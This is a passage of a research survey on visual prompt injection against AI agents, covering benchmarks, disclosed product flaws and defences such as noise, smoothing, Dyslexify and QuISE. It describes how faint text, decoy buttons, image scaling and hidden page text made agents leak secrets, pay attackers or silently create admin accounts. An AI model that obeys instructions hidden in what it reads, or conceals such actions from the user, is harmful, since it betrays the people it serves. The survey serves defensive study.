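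1 − (1 − p)^n.

In one test, researchers warned GPT-4 Turbo about pop-ups at every step and reworded the pop-ups to get around the warning. The model clicked on them at 10.4% of steps and at least once in 44% of tasks. If each step carried an independent 10.4% chance of a click, a five-step task would have a 42% chance of at least one.

### Instructions in adverts, chats and emails

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) has 306 test cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. The agent is given an ordinary task, such as buying the cheapest glasses, but a pop-up, message or email on the page contains an instruction to do something else, such as finding a file of bank details and using it to fill in a form. The attacker knows nothing about the model or the user's request.

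Some agents could use only a browser, while others could also open files and run programs. Three language models judged each log by majority vote, and their verdicts matched human labels at least 95% of the time. The table shows how often agents attempted the attacker's task, then how often they completed it. GPT-5 is the newest model with reported scores.

| Imitated service | GPT-5, browser only | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser only | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whole computer |
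|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100% / 97% | 100% / 100% | 48% / 32% |
| Booking.com | 100% / 84% | 100% / 98% | 59% / 37% |
| BBC News | 100% / 97% | 100% / 97% | 19% / 17% |
| Messaging | 80% / 77% | 23% / 17% | 59% / 46% |
| Email | 57% / 50% | 42% / 37% | 39% / 37% |

The browser figures are weak evidence about images because the instructions were also in the page's code. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that cannot read images, attempted every attack on the imitations of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News. The agents with access to the whole computer relied on screenshots, so their lower scores are the better measure of a visual attack. But these agents also had extra protection from Anthropic's software and faced different test cases, so it is hard to say why the same Claude model did better with whole-computer access than in the browser on three of the five services.

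VPI-Bench mainly measures whether agents obey injected instructions, but they may obey partly because they hold a false belief about what the user wants. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 97% of the email attacks when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but only 17% when the user had asked for a summary. An instruction to send something looks more like part of the user's request when that request already involves sending messages.

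Cao, Lim and colleagues also recorded how often an agent recognised the attack and declined to act, one of the few measures of suspicion in these experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 64% of cases on the imitation of Booking.com, compared with 17% for the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both did so in fewer than 16% of the email cases. An agent that called an email suspicious but followed it anyway would count as misled, just like one that never questioned it.

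### An app with messages only the agent notices

A mobile app's publisher controls everything it displays. In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) modified 13 open-source Android apps so that agents would pick up messages that users overlook. They wrote the text in a colour only 12 steps out of 255 away from the background. They also placed a decoy button beneath the phone's front camera, which hides part of the display from the user but not from a screenshot.

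In an example for a cloud storage app, the message on the left reads "Cloud sharing is locked. Verify account first", and the one on the right tells the agent to tap "OK" to enable file sharing. Other versions falsely report that a session has expired or that the user lacks permission.

None of the 186 participants who viewed a screenshot, or the nine others who used an altered app on their own phones, noticed the faint text unprompted. Even after learning where to look, 37% of the 186 couldn't see it.

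The team tested five agents with up to three models each on 546 tasks. The attacker could rehearse on similar tasks and query the agents beforehand, but could not change the text after the app was installed. An agent counted as misled on a task if it clicked the decoy within five steps in at least two of three runs.

The five agents clicked the decoy at an average rate of 67%, but three of them read only a text version of the screen. AppAgent, which works from screenshots alone, clicked it in 56% to 84% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of task. M3A, which combines screenshots with other information about the screen, did so in 75% to 99%. Both ran on Qwen3.5-Flash and GPT-4o, and M3A also ran on the small model Gemma 4 E4B.

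This attack gives better reason than the others to think that false claims changed what agents did. The team used Qwen3.5-Flash to compare nine lures before tuning their wording. Lures that misreported the state of the app, for example by saying it was locked, unsafe or logged out, misled the agents 42% of the time on average, compared with 21% for lures that presented the decoy as a shortcut and 12% for those that recommended it or drew attention to it.

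All of the lures steered the agent towards the decoy, so if agents simply tapped whatever the text pointed to, the supposed reason for tapping should have mattered less than it did. The evidence is indirect, because the averages include text-only agents and Li and colleagues report no test in which the screen also showed that the session was active.

More reasoning did not protect Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the only agent they tested at different reasoning levels. The rate on tasks that the app supported rose from 43% with minimal reasoning to 79% with high reasoning. That agent read only text, but Nie and colleagues also found that extra reasoning gave no consistent protection against altered pictures. A model that accepts "session expired" as a fact may use the extra steps to work out how to log in again.

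Such an error would be hard for the user to investigate. If asked why it tapped "OK", the agent might answer truthfully that it saw a request in the app to verify the account, but the user would find no such request on the same screen.

### What a simulation leaves out

Imitation pages have less variety than real ones. Chameleon's test pages contained new pictures and requests but used the same site templates as its training pages, so the results don't show whether the attack would still work after a site redesign. Attacks are also somewhat less effective in working software. In Li and colleagues' study, the average attack success rate was 77% when the researchers fed altered screens or text directly to the agents and 67% in installed apps.

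Simulations can also leave out inconsistencies that occur on live websites. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found tickers, clocks and counters on live sites that changed after software saved the page's text but before it took the screenshot. Four open models reported the outdated value in 38% to 88% of 42 such cases. An attacker could benefit from this confusion, which arises even without an attack.

Most of these experiments connect a model to a research framework, so GPT-5's score in VPI-Bench does not measure how OpenAI's own agent would perform. In its own product, a company may require confirmation before a payment, block suspicious pages or have a second model check each action. In the train ticket example, a confirmation request would help only if it showed the user that a payment had already gone through. If the agent wrote the request itself, it might repeat the false claim that the payment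 had failed and ask whether to try again.

The tests largely leave out that exchange with the user. Their main scores cover clicks, commands and completed tasks, not the agent's closing report. An agent that follows a false notice might report it as fact, mention that something looked odd, or leave it out, and would get the same score in each case.

Fixed test cases also don't show what a persistent attacker could achieve. Zhang, Yu and Yang made their pop-ups more effective against a warned agent by deleting the words "Please click". Someone attacking a real product could try many such changes and keep those that work. But real attackers often lack information that was supplied in the experiments, such as the user's request or the position of the right button. The simulated rates could therefore be too low for some attacks and too high for others.

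## Reports from deployed products

Evidence about deployed products comes from flaws that researchers disclose, attacks that security firms find in use, and tests that developers run on their own models. Almost all of it concerns attackers who want an assistant to take some action. Any false statement is usually a by-product, as when an assistant reports that a job is finished without mentioning what else it did.

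### Screenshots in an AI browser

Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity, lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask the browser's assistant about it. In October 2025, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib) showed that text too faint for the user to notice could take control of the assistant. Comet passed the text from the screenshot to its language model without separating it from the user's question. The model treated the attacker's words as a request and could act on them with the browser's tools, including on sites where the user was signed in.

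The vision-language model may not have read the faint text itself. Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet used separate text-recognition software, but they couldn't check because Comet's code is not public. If they were right, the flaw lay in how Comet combined two pieces of text, and a model with better perception would not have fixed it.

The researchers reported the flaw to Perplexity on October 1 and published it on October 21. Their timeline lists no reply, but Perplexity responded to an earlier report about hidden text on web pages. In the earlier attack, a Reddit post made Comet fetch a one-time password from the user's Gmail account and disclose it. According to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity's Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*, Perplexity said it had fixed that flaw and knew of no compromised data. The researchers found the attack still worked weeks after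 the claimed fix.

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, a rival browser maker. Brave was developing its own browsing agent, as they explain in *Agentic Browser Security*, so it had a commercial reason to publicise a competitor's flaws. This casts more doubt on their choice of products than on the demonstration, which Perplexity could try to repeat. They also tested Fellou, another AI browser, which showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones. To trigger the attack, the user only had to ask Fellou to open the attacker's page.

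### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

Many products shrink large pictures before a model processes them. The security firm Trail of Bits used this step to hide instructions in high-resolution images, according to Daily Security Review's *Image-Scaling Prompt Injection Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Systems*. The instructions appeared only in the smaller copy, and the firm used them to extract users' data from several AI platforms. The attack builds on work that researchers at TU Braunschweig presented in 2020.

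Shrinking an image to a quarter of its width and height leaves one pixel for every 16 in the original. Some methods calculate each new pixel mostly from a few of the old ones, so a pattern in those few pixels can dominate the small copy while remaining inconspicuous in the original. İncidelen and colleagues found a related effect with DecoyBench, where models could read a shaded phrase only after the image had shrunk.

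In the Trail of Bits demonstration, the user and the model received different pictures. The same method could presumably deliver a false label instead of an instruction, and a user who opened the original file to check the answer would not see the label. But the demonstration was about stealing data, so it doesn't show how confidently a model would repeat such a label.

### Pictures in software projects

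Two disclosures in July 2026 involved coding assistants, which read a project's files and write or change its code. In the first, called Ghostcommit, the academic ASSET Research Group put instructions in a PNG image and added a settings file with an instruction to trust the image. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), when a developer later gave the assistant an ordinary task, it followed the instructions in the image, read secret files such as those holding passwords, and copied their contents into the project's code in disguised form.

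The attack exploits a gap in how people and software review proposed changes. A human reviewer may read the code and never open the picture. *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images* (Cyber Security News) reports that two automated reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, flagged a plain-text version of the request as a severe problem.

The same Claude Sonnet model behaved differently in different products. In Cursor and Antigravity, it read the instructions in the image and copied the secrets. In Anthropic's Claude Code, it read the same instructions but refused, saying that leaking secrets was inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model tested. Sonnet could read the image in all three products, so the software around the model, rather than its perception, seems to have determined whether it treated the text as a legitimate part of the job.

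The second disclosure, InkJect, came from the AI security company DeepKeep. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes a developer who asked a model to add a simple information page to a website. An image in the project's public files contained further instructions, and the model also built a login system with an administrator account for the attacker. The developer saw no sign that the model had done anything beyond the request.

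DeepKeep hid text commands in images and tested them on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version made the text nearly invisible, and the other distorted it so that text-recognition scanners couldn't read it. All four models obeyed both versions, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* ("A seemingly empty picture is a full command for AI"). DeepKeep says the models would have refused the same commands in plain text.

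These reports show that the attack is possible but not how often it works. Davison says that success rates varied between models but doesn't give the rates, so "all four obeyed" could mean that the models obeyed nearly every time or only once in many attempts. DeepKeep also has a commercial interest in the findings. Its chief technology officer, Yossi Altevet, used the announcement to argue that businesses need "purpose-built security". The company disclosed the flaw to OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither Davison nor Antipov reports a response from them.

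InkJect comes closer than Ghostcommit to producing a false statement, because it left the developer with a false belief about what the model had done. But the model's closing message could still be true if it said only that the information page was ready. A test for confident falsehoods would ask the model whether it had created any new accounts. A firm "no" would be a confident falsehood, though the model might instead expose the attack by truthfully answering "yes".

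### Attacks found on websites and in emails

Criminals have also begun to target AI agents, but the main 2026 reports describe hidden text rather than images. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) covers two campaigns that the security firm Zscaler found in July. In both, the attackers pushed their websites up the search rankings and hid instructions on them, either in off-screen text or in data that websites include for machines.

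One site posed as documentation for a software library. It claimed that a worthless licence key would fix an error, and told coding agents to buy the key by sending $3 to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet.

The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and was designed more directly to make agents believe something false. It contained hidden instructions for agents to treat the site as the "authoritative" DeBank and rank it first. An agent that followed them could recommend the fake site to a user who had only asked where to find the real one.

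Zscaler then ran its own agent on both sites with 26 language models. Four models, including versions of Llama and Gemini, made the fraudulent payment. On the DeBank test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake site to be legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. No model made this mistake when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison.

That comparison is informative because it resembles the test for belief that Ward and colleagues proposed. If GPT-5.4 and Claude had only been obeying the order to call the site authoritative, the genuine site should have made less difference. Their answers changed with the evidence, which suggests that the hidden text had misled them about the facts. However, Zscaler's test concerned written claims, and Mascellino gives no measure of how sure the models were.

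In October, the security firm Barracuda described phishing emails that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that a person who overlooked the email might still see it in an assistant's summary of the inbox. Instructions hidden in the email could make the assistant present it as legitimate or urgent.

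Some of Barracuda's other examples also aim to produce a false statement. A CV contained hidden instructions for a screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. An invoice contained instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task to its summary, to change the supplier's payment details. If these attacks worked, the user would read an unhedged falsehood, but the attacker would have dictated both the claim and its certainty. Barracuda listed four common ways to hide such text, none of which involves an image, and did not say how widespread the campaign was.

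Attackers may be avoiding images because text is easier. Hidden page text reaches any agent that reads a site's code, even one that can't process images, while an instruction in an image reaches only agents that view the image. Some attacks don't need misleading content. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome that let another browser extension fake a user's click and make Claude read the user's email. The lack of images in these campaigns is therefore weak evidence that image attacks would fail.

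### Why false answers may go unreported

A false answer about a photograph may leave no evidence beyond a line in a private conversation, whereas an attack that makes an agent act usually leaves more, such as an extra administrator account or a payment to an unknown wallet. Users who believe the answer have no reason to complain, and if they later learn that it was wrong, it looks like an ordinary mistake, since models often make confident mistakes about unaltered pictures.

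Some invented numbers show how easily such attacks could escape notice. Suppose manipulated images mislead 1,000 people, one in 20 later discovers the error, and one in 50 of those suspects the picture and reports it. The expected number of reports is

1,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1.

If people report independently, there is a 37% chance that nobody reports anything. A report would be hard to confirm if the website had since replaced the picture or the assistant's maker had updated the model.

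Such attacks may still be rare. With a million victims, the same assumptions would give about 1,000 reports, which would be hard to miss. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against a mass campaign than against a few dishonest sellers altering their product photographs.

### What developers measure

Anthropic publishes success rates for prompt injection in its system cards, which describe a model's pre-release tests. The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for later models come from The Decoder's article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

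| Model | Test | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
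| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The graphical-interface results come closest to measuring injection through screenshots, because Claude works from screenshots in that test. Opus 4.6 was far weaker against injection there than in the coding test. The tasks and attacks also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from reading instructions in pictures.

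Repeated attempts helped the attacker less than the first-attempt success rate would suggest. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would reach 79%. The actual attacks took up to 200 attempts to reach that rate, so some scenarios were probably easy to break and others very hard. The test may also have been small, since 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 successes out of 14 scenarios. If there were 14 scenarios, the safeguards stopped the attacker in only three more of them.

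Opus 5's result of zero successful attacks is impressive, but it comes from a different test and doesn't prove that the model is immune. If the true success rate were 2.3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 129 independent scenarios. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every reported injection test, but it also describes a new weakness. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the model resists instructions on web pages better than before but is more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste. The weakness might extend to images, because a screenshot a user submits also arrives as part of the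 user's message, but this is an open question.

Resistance also varies between developers. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, which summarizes results from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers 14 models on another Gray Swan test. After 100 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.8% of the time against Mythos Preview and up to 75.6% against Gemini models. None of the figures here covers GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which is newer than the Gemini models tested.

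Most of these numbers come from a company testing its own products, so its choice of tests matters. Selective reporting is less of a concern because Anthropic published the unflattering results for Opus 4.6 and Gray Swan is an outside firm. A larger problem for studying confident falsehoods is that these tests, like most of the simulated ones, measure whether agents obey, not what they believe or how certain they are.

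Developers test honesty and resistance to prompt injection separately. An earlier Anthropic system card has one chapter on honesty, with tests of factual questions and false premises, and another on agents, with injection tests for coding, computer use and browser use. The contents of Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show that the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also separates the two subjects. A model could get a perfect injection score by ignoring every instruction on a screen, yet still say Roaccutane is safe during pregnancy when shown the altered photograph, which contains no instructions.

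## Tests of defences in the model and on the image

A defence against images like the altered photograph of Roaccutane has to correct what the model perceives. Developers can retrain the vision encoder, clean the picture before the model processes it, or edit out misleading words. Trials of these defences mostly measure accuracy, not whether a model that still answers wrongly has become less confident.

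### Training the encoder on altered images

In adversarial training, a gradient search looks for the perturbation that does the most harm to the model's answer, and the model then learns to give the right answer anyway. The aim is to find the weights θ that minimise

average over examples of [max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, q, y)],

where x is an image, q is a question about it and y is the right answer. L is the training loss, and the maximum covers every perturbation δ within the budget. The search has to continue throughout training, because each change to the weights changes which perturbations do the most harm.

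Many earlier defences retrained only CLIP's vision encoder and then put it back into a finished model. Two of them, FARE and Sim-CLIP, keep the new encoder's output close to the original's so that the language model can still use it. Malik and colleagues argue that this restriction limits the protection. They built versions of LLaVA-1.5 with encoders that other researchers had trained without this restriction, and trained the rest of the model to work with them.

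The table gives average accuracy on four sets of questions. The attack is the thorough search at 8/255 that cut the standard model's accuracy to zero. The last column covers the only set that asks about text in the picture.

| Vision encoder | Clean images | Attacked images | Clean images, questions about text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 55% | 0% | 43% |
| FARE | 49% | 14% | 31% |
| Sim-CLIP | 46% | 13% | 25% |
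| Trained on altered photographs with labels | 37% | 10% | 10% |
| Trained on altered web images with captions | 52% | 26% | 39% |
| Same encoder, plus adversarial training of the rest of the model | 49% | 30% | 36% |

Training on captions seems to matter a great deal. The encoder trained only on labelled photographs did worst, although it was also the smallest in the table. Two larger encoders trained first on captions and then on labelled photographs reached 21% and 22% under attack.

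Adversarial training of the rest of the model helped only when the encoder was already robust. With standard CLIP, it lowered accuracy on clean images from 55% to 37% and left accuracy under attack at zero. When Malik's team also adjusted the robust encoder during this training, the model became more vulnerable to strong attacks.

Even the best version answered only 30% of the questions correctly under attack. On ordinary pictures, the F1 score for questions about whether an object is present (which falls when a model reports absent objects or misses real ones) was 86 with standard CLIP, 85 with the best robust version and 77 with FARE. Some robust encoders therefore make false statements more common when there is no attack. Most of these results concern LLaVA-1.5, so they are weak evidence about how much newer models would gain.

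### Cleaning the picture

An adversarial perturbation depends on a precise pattern of pixel values, so slightly altering the whole picture may disrupt it. JPEG compression discards fine variation, and reducing the bit depth rounds each colour value to one of fewer levels. Jain and colleagues describe a method called feature squeezing, which compares a model's predictions before and after such a change and treats a large difference as a sign of attack.

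An alarm could help a product express doubt as well as restore its accuracy, because the product could decline to answer when the two predictions differ. But Jain and colleagues consider such cleaning only partly effective against attackers who adapt to it. It also does little against attacks such as a sticky note, which don't rely on fragile pixel patterns. Cleaning alone can also change a model's answers, as JPEG compression did in tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues.

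Diffusion purification changes the image more. It adds noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses an image generator to remove the noise and reconstruct a natural-looking picture. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much forces the generator to invent detail, which could be dangerous if it changed the small print on a medicine packet. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work that used this method on jailbreak images. Success against jailbreaks means fewer harmful replies, which is weaker evidence that the method would restore a correct reading of a photograph.

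Malik's team tested a simpler defence, adding random noise to each image just before LLaVA-1.5 processed it. This raised accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, with little loss on clean images. The noise seems to push the encoder's output back towards what it would have been without the attack. The cosine similarity between the outputs for attacked and clean images rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as the team added more noise. For the best robust version of the model, the similarity was about 0.95 with or without noise.

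### Attackers who know about the defence

A trial that adds a defence to a set of existing attack images shows only that the defence disrupts those images. Once a product adopts the defence, an attacker can include it in the search and look for a perturbation that survives it. Random noise makes this harder, because the attacker can't predict the exact noise the product will add. But the attacker can average over many examples of it, choosing δ to maximise

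(1/N) × [L(x + δ + n₁) + L(x + δ + n₂) + … + L(x + δ + n_N)],

where n₁ to n_N are separate samples of noise. A perturbation that does well on this average should also work with noise the attacker has not seen.

Malik's team gave their attacker this averaging method, and noise still improved accuracy substantially. They acknowledge that noise doesn't protect against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, and recommend it only where the attacker lacks that knowledge. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues used noise to protect a confidence score, averaging over the noise was enough to defeat the defence. Noise may protect a model's answers better than its confidence scores, but the two teams used different models and searches, so the comparison is only suggestive.

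### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Randomised smoothing turns added noise into a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It makes many noisy copies of an image, has a classifier label each one, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this label cannot change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula requires p above one half. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. In practice the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, because the defender has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies.

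Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and 90% of the noisy copies get the label "death cap". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R is 0.32. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the picture a distance of about 12.2, which is 38 times the guaranteed distance. If an attacker changes every value equally, the guarantee covers a change of only about 0.2/255 to each. An attack at 8/255 might still fail, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

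The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the label is correct. If the classifier wrongly labels the original photograph as an oyster mushroom, smoothing protects that label just as firmly. But smoothing does offer a natural way to express doubt, and Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstains when the vote is too close.

Extending this to a model that writes sentences is difficult. Jain and colleagues list work that certifies the encoders of vision-language models, but describe certifying the whole process, including step-by-step text generation, as unsolved. The number of possible answers is much larger, and two noisy copies can produce different sentences that mean the same thing.

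### Stopping CLIP from passing on words

CLIP's image encoder represents a written word and the pictured object in the same embedding, so a defence against misleading words has to weaken the word's influence without losing the object. It doesn't need to find hidden pixel patterns.

Defense-Prefix changes the captions that CLIP compares with a picture, but not the image encoder. In "a photo of a dog", it inserts a learned token before "dog". Training adjusts this token until the caption matches pictures of dogs better than pictures containing the written word "dog".

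Dyslexify, the method of Hufe and colleagues, switches off attention heads instead. It ranks the heads by how much attention they give to text, then tries switching them off one at a time, starting with the highest. A head stays on if switching it off doesn't improve accuracy on mislabelled pictures. The process ends when accuracy on clean pictures would fall by one percentage point, or when too many attempts in a row bring no improvement. Dyslexify switches off between 8 and 29 heads, depending on the model. These heads can no longer write to the summary token, but the rest of the network works as before.

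In July 2026, Liu and colleagues replaced this trial-and-error search with a statistical test. They scored each head by how strongly text contributed to its output and switched off the heads that stood out from others in the same layer. Finding these heads took 1,280 images and less than a minute on one processor. The table gives accuracy on mislabelled pictures, averaged over five CLIP models.

| Defence | Sticky notes (RTA-100) | Sticky notes (Disentangling) | Sticky notes (PAINT) | Labels added by an image editor |
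|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 51% | 55% | 58% |
| Defense-Prefix | 64% | 68% | 68% | 70% |
| Dyslexify | 67% | 68% | 70% | 73% |
| Liu and colleagues | 72% | 79% | 75% | 77% |

All three defences kept accuracy on clean photographs at about 81%. The comparison somewhat favours the newest method because Liu's team limited Dyslexify to the same small share of training images. With the full set, Dyslexify's average on the three sticky-note tests rises to between 69% and 72%. Two of those tests contain fewer than 200 photographs each.

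Hufe's team also tried Dyslexify on a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions. On one dataset, misleading text cut accuracy from 84% to 62%, and switching off the heads restored it to 81%. On another, accuracy fell from 36% to 19% and recovered only to 24%.

Dyslexify makes models worse at reading, lowering accuracy on a test of recognising printed words by 8 to 30 percentage points. The smallest model had the largest drop, from 55.5% to 25.0%. Hufe and colleagues recommend the altered models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the need to read.

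A much cruder defence did better than Dyslexify on mislabelled pictures. Hufe's team used text-detection software to find the words and blurred them heavily, which gave higher accuracy for all five models. But blurring has to run on every image, and it destroys useful text along with false text.

Neither study tested an attacker who had adapted to the defence. Hufe and colleagues argue that such a test isn't feasible because an attacker can't compute gradients through the choice of a word. But an attacker can search by trial and error, as Yang and colleagues did with decoy icons. Hufe and colleagues also warn that someone could design pictures to draw more attention from the heads that carry text.

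Switching off heads did little to protect the full vision-language models that Liu's team tested, but one of the heads that Hufe's team found in CLIP could be useful as a detector. Its attention distinguished mislabelled pictures from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.89, and many of the ordinary pictures it flagged contained incidental text such as watermarks. Because the head responds to any text, a warning based on it would show only that a picture contains words, whether or not they are false.

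### Asking the model to inspect the text

Developers who can't change a model's weights can use artifact-aware prompting, which instructs the model to inspect the picture for suspicious text or logos, then answer the question with its inspection notes in view. *QuISE* reports that this corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors that misleading words had caused. It also turned 2% to 13% of right answers into wrong ones.

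The results varied by model and by attack. The prompt raised InternVL3.5's accuracy on handwritten notes from 79% to 89% but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's from 93% to 87%. It also lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on self-generated labels, which can include a persuasive explanation. A model misled by a false label may also fail to flag it as suspicious, so inspecting the label may reinforce the error.

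Prompts are even less useful against altered pixels. Malik's team warned LLaVA in the prompt that an image might be, or definitely was, adversarially perturbed. These warnings barely improved captions under a strong attack when the model used the standard encoder. They helped more when it used a robust encoder, presumably because the visual tokens then still contained enough correct information for the model to use.

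### QuISE

False words do the most harm when they could answer the user's question, so QuISE replaces them with words that could not answer it. It needs no access to the model's weights.

1. The model reads all the text in the picture, and separate software finds where each piece is. The model then picks out the text that could affect its answer.
2. The software erases that text. The model checks candidate words from a fixed list and keeps two for each place, both unrelated to the question and to the rest of the picture.
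3. An editing program makes two copies of the picture, each with a different replacement, and the model answers the question about both.
4. If the two answers are valid and identical, QuISE returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the answer to the original picture.

Suppose a photograph shows a clock beside a note reading "taxi", and the model answers "taxi" when the user asks what the object is. QuISE makes two copies of the photograph and changes the note to "justice" in one and "theory" in the other. The model answers "clock" for both copies, so QuISE replaces "taxi" with "clock". If the user had asked what the note said, the model would have answered "justice" for one copy and "theory" for the other. Because those answers disagree, QuISE would have kept the original answer, "taxi", which is correct for that question.

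The test covered 8,558 attacked pictures per model, using the handwritten, scene-planned and self-generated attacks, plus sticky notes with computer-printed words. The errors corrected are only those on questions the model had answered correctly before the attack. The answers spoiled are those that were right despite the attack but wrong after the defence.

| Model | Accuracy: no defence | Accuracy: inspection prompt | Accuracy: QuISE | Errors corrected by QuISE | Right answers spoiled by QuISE |
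|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 52.0% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 46.2% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 45.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 71.9% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

Self-generated attacks make up more than half of the test, so they strongly influence these averages. QuISE raised accuracy on them by 22 to 47 percentage points. The gain was small where GPT-4.1-mini already did well, and the inspection prompt did slightly better than QuISE on text planned for the scene (93.4% against 92.4%).

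The very low rate of spoiled answers was measured on pictures with misleading added text. To measure how much the defence harms answers when text is useful, the researchers used 1,000 questions that required reading words in unaltered pictures. The next table compares rules for accepting an edited answer, all tested with Qwen2.5-VL.

| Rule | Attack-caused errors corrected | Share of text-reading score kept |
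|---|---|---|
| Accept one edited answer | 76% | 40% |
| Accept if two agree (QuISE) | 74% | 80% |
| Accept if two of three agree | 77% | 76% |
| Accept if all three agree | 72% | 83% |

Requiring agreement therefore does little to correct attacks and mainly protects useful text. The protection is incomplete because two edited copies can lead to the same wrong answer. For example, if a user asks for the brand on a red drinks can and QuISE replaces the real name in both copies, the model might guess the same famous brand each time. QuISE would then replace a correct answer with a false one, which would look well supported because the two copies agreed.

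In tests on unaltered pictures of aircraft, food and common objects, QuISE never turned a right answer into a wrong one across 9,006 questions that didn't require reading. It needs extra software and several more calls to the model for each question it edits. The attack pictures came from benchmarks designed without QuISE in mind, so the results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who expected the edits.

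### Disagreement without doubt

QuISE itself never abstains. When the edited answers disagree, it returns the original answer without warning the user. A warning would be useful because the disagreement may mean that the answer depends on text in the picture.

QuISE's treatment of refusals has the same effect. Suppose the model answers "taxi" for the original photograph and "clock" for one edited copy, but says it can't tell for the other. QuISE counts the refusal as invalid and returns "taxi". If the model declined to answer for both copies, the user would still receive the false answer "taxi".

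This is a reasonable choice if accuracy is the goal, because many questions are about text. Abstaining after every disagreement would mean refusing legitimate questions, such as what a shop sign says. A less drastic option would be to return the original answer with a warning that it relies on words in the picture. The warning would be accurate for both the shop sign and the false label, and would prompt the user to check the source. QuISE's published scores measure only whether answers are right or wrong, so adding such a warning would not improve them.

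### When the answer is in the text

A sticky note next to a clock is an easy case in one respect, because the clock is still visible once the note is removed. An agent reading a screen often has no such independent evidence. If the page shows a false "Payment failed" notice, that notice may be the only sign of what happened to the payment.

Erasing the notice would leave the agent without an answer. QuISE would probably find that the edited pages led to different answers or refusals, and would return the agent's original reading, "failed". It would do the same with a genuine notice. The meaning of the words doesn't distinguish the fake notice from a genuine one, so the agent has to find out who wrote them or check the order history.

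Dyslexify has the opposite problem, since an agent that can't read can't find the "Pay" button. Assistants that interpret documents, road signs or medicine labels also need to read text. An assistant that ignored all the words on a packet of Roaccutane would lose its best evidence about the medicine inside.

*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) offers a possible compromise. Its vision encoder takes a written instruction along with the image and can represent either the object or the text. In a test on photographs with false labels in the middle, an instruction to ignore the text made the encoder more robust. Deciding when to give that instruction is difficult, though. An agent on a shopping page has to read the price and the buttons while distrusting an advertisement beside them, so one instruction for the whole screen would not be enough.

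### Which trials measured doubt

The next table groups the defences by what their trials measured. It includes two sets of remedies for attacked confidence scores, and the training that taught models to decline.

| Defence | Accuracy | Confidence | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust encoders and added noise in LLaVA (Malik and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Dyslexify (Hufe and colleagues) | Yes | Label probabilities, in one experiment | No |
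| Training-free head removal (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
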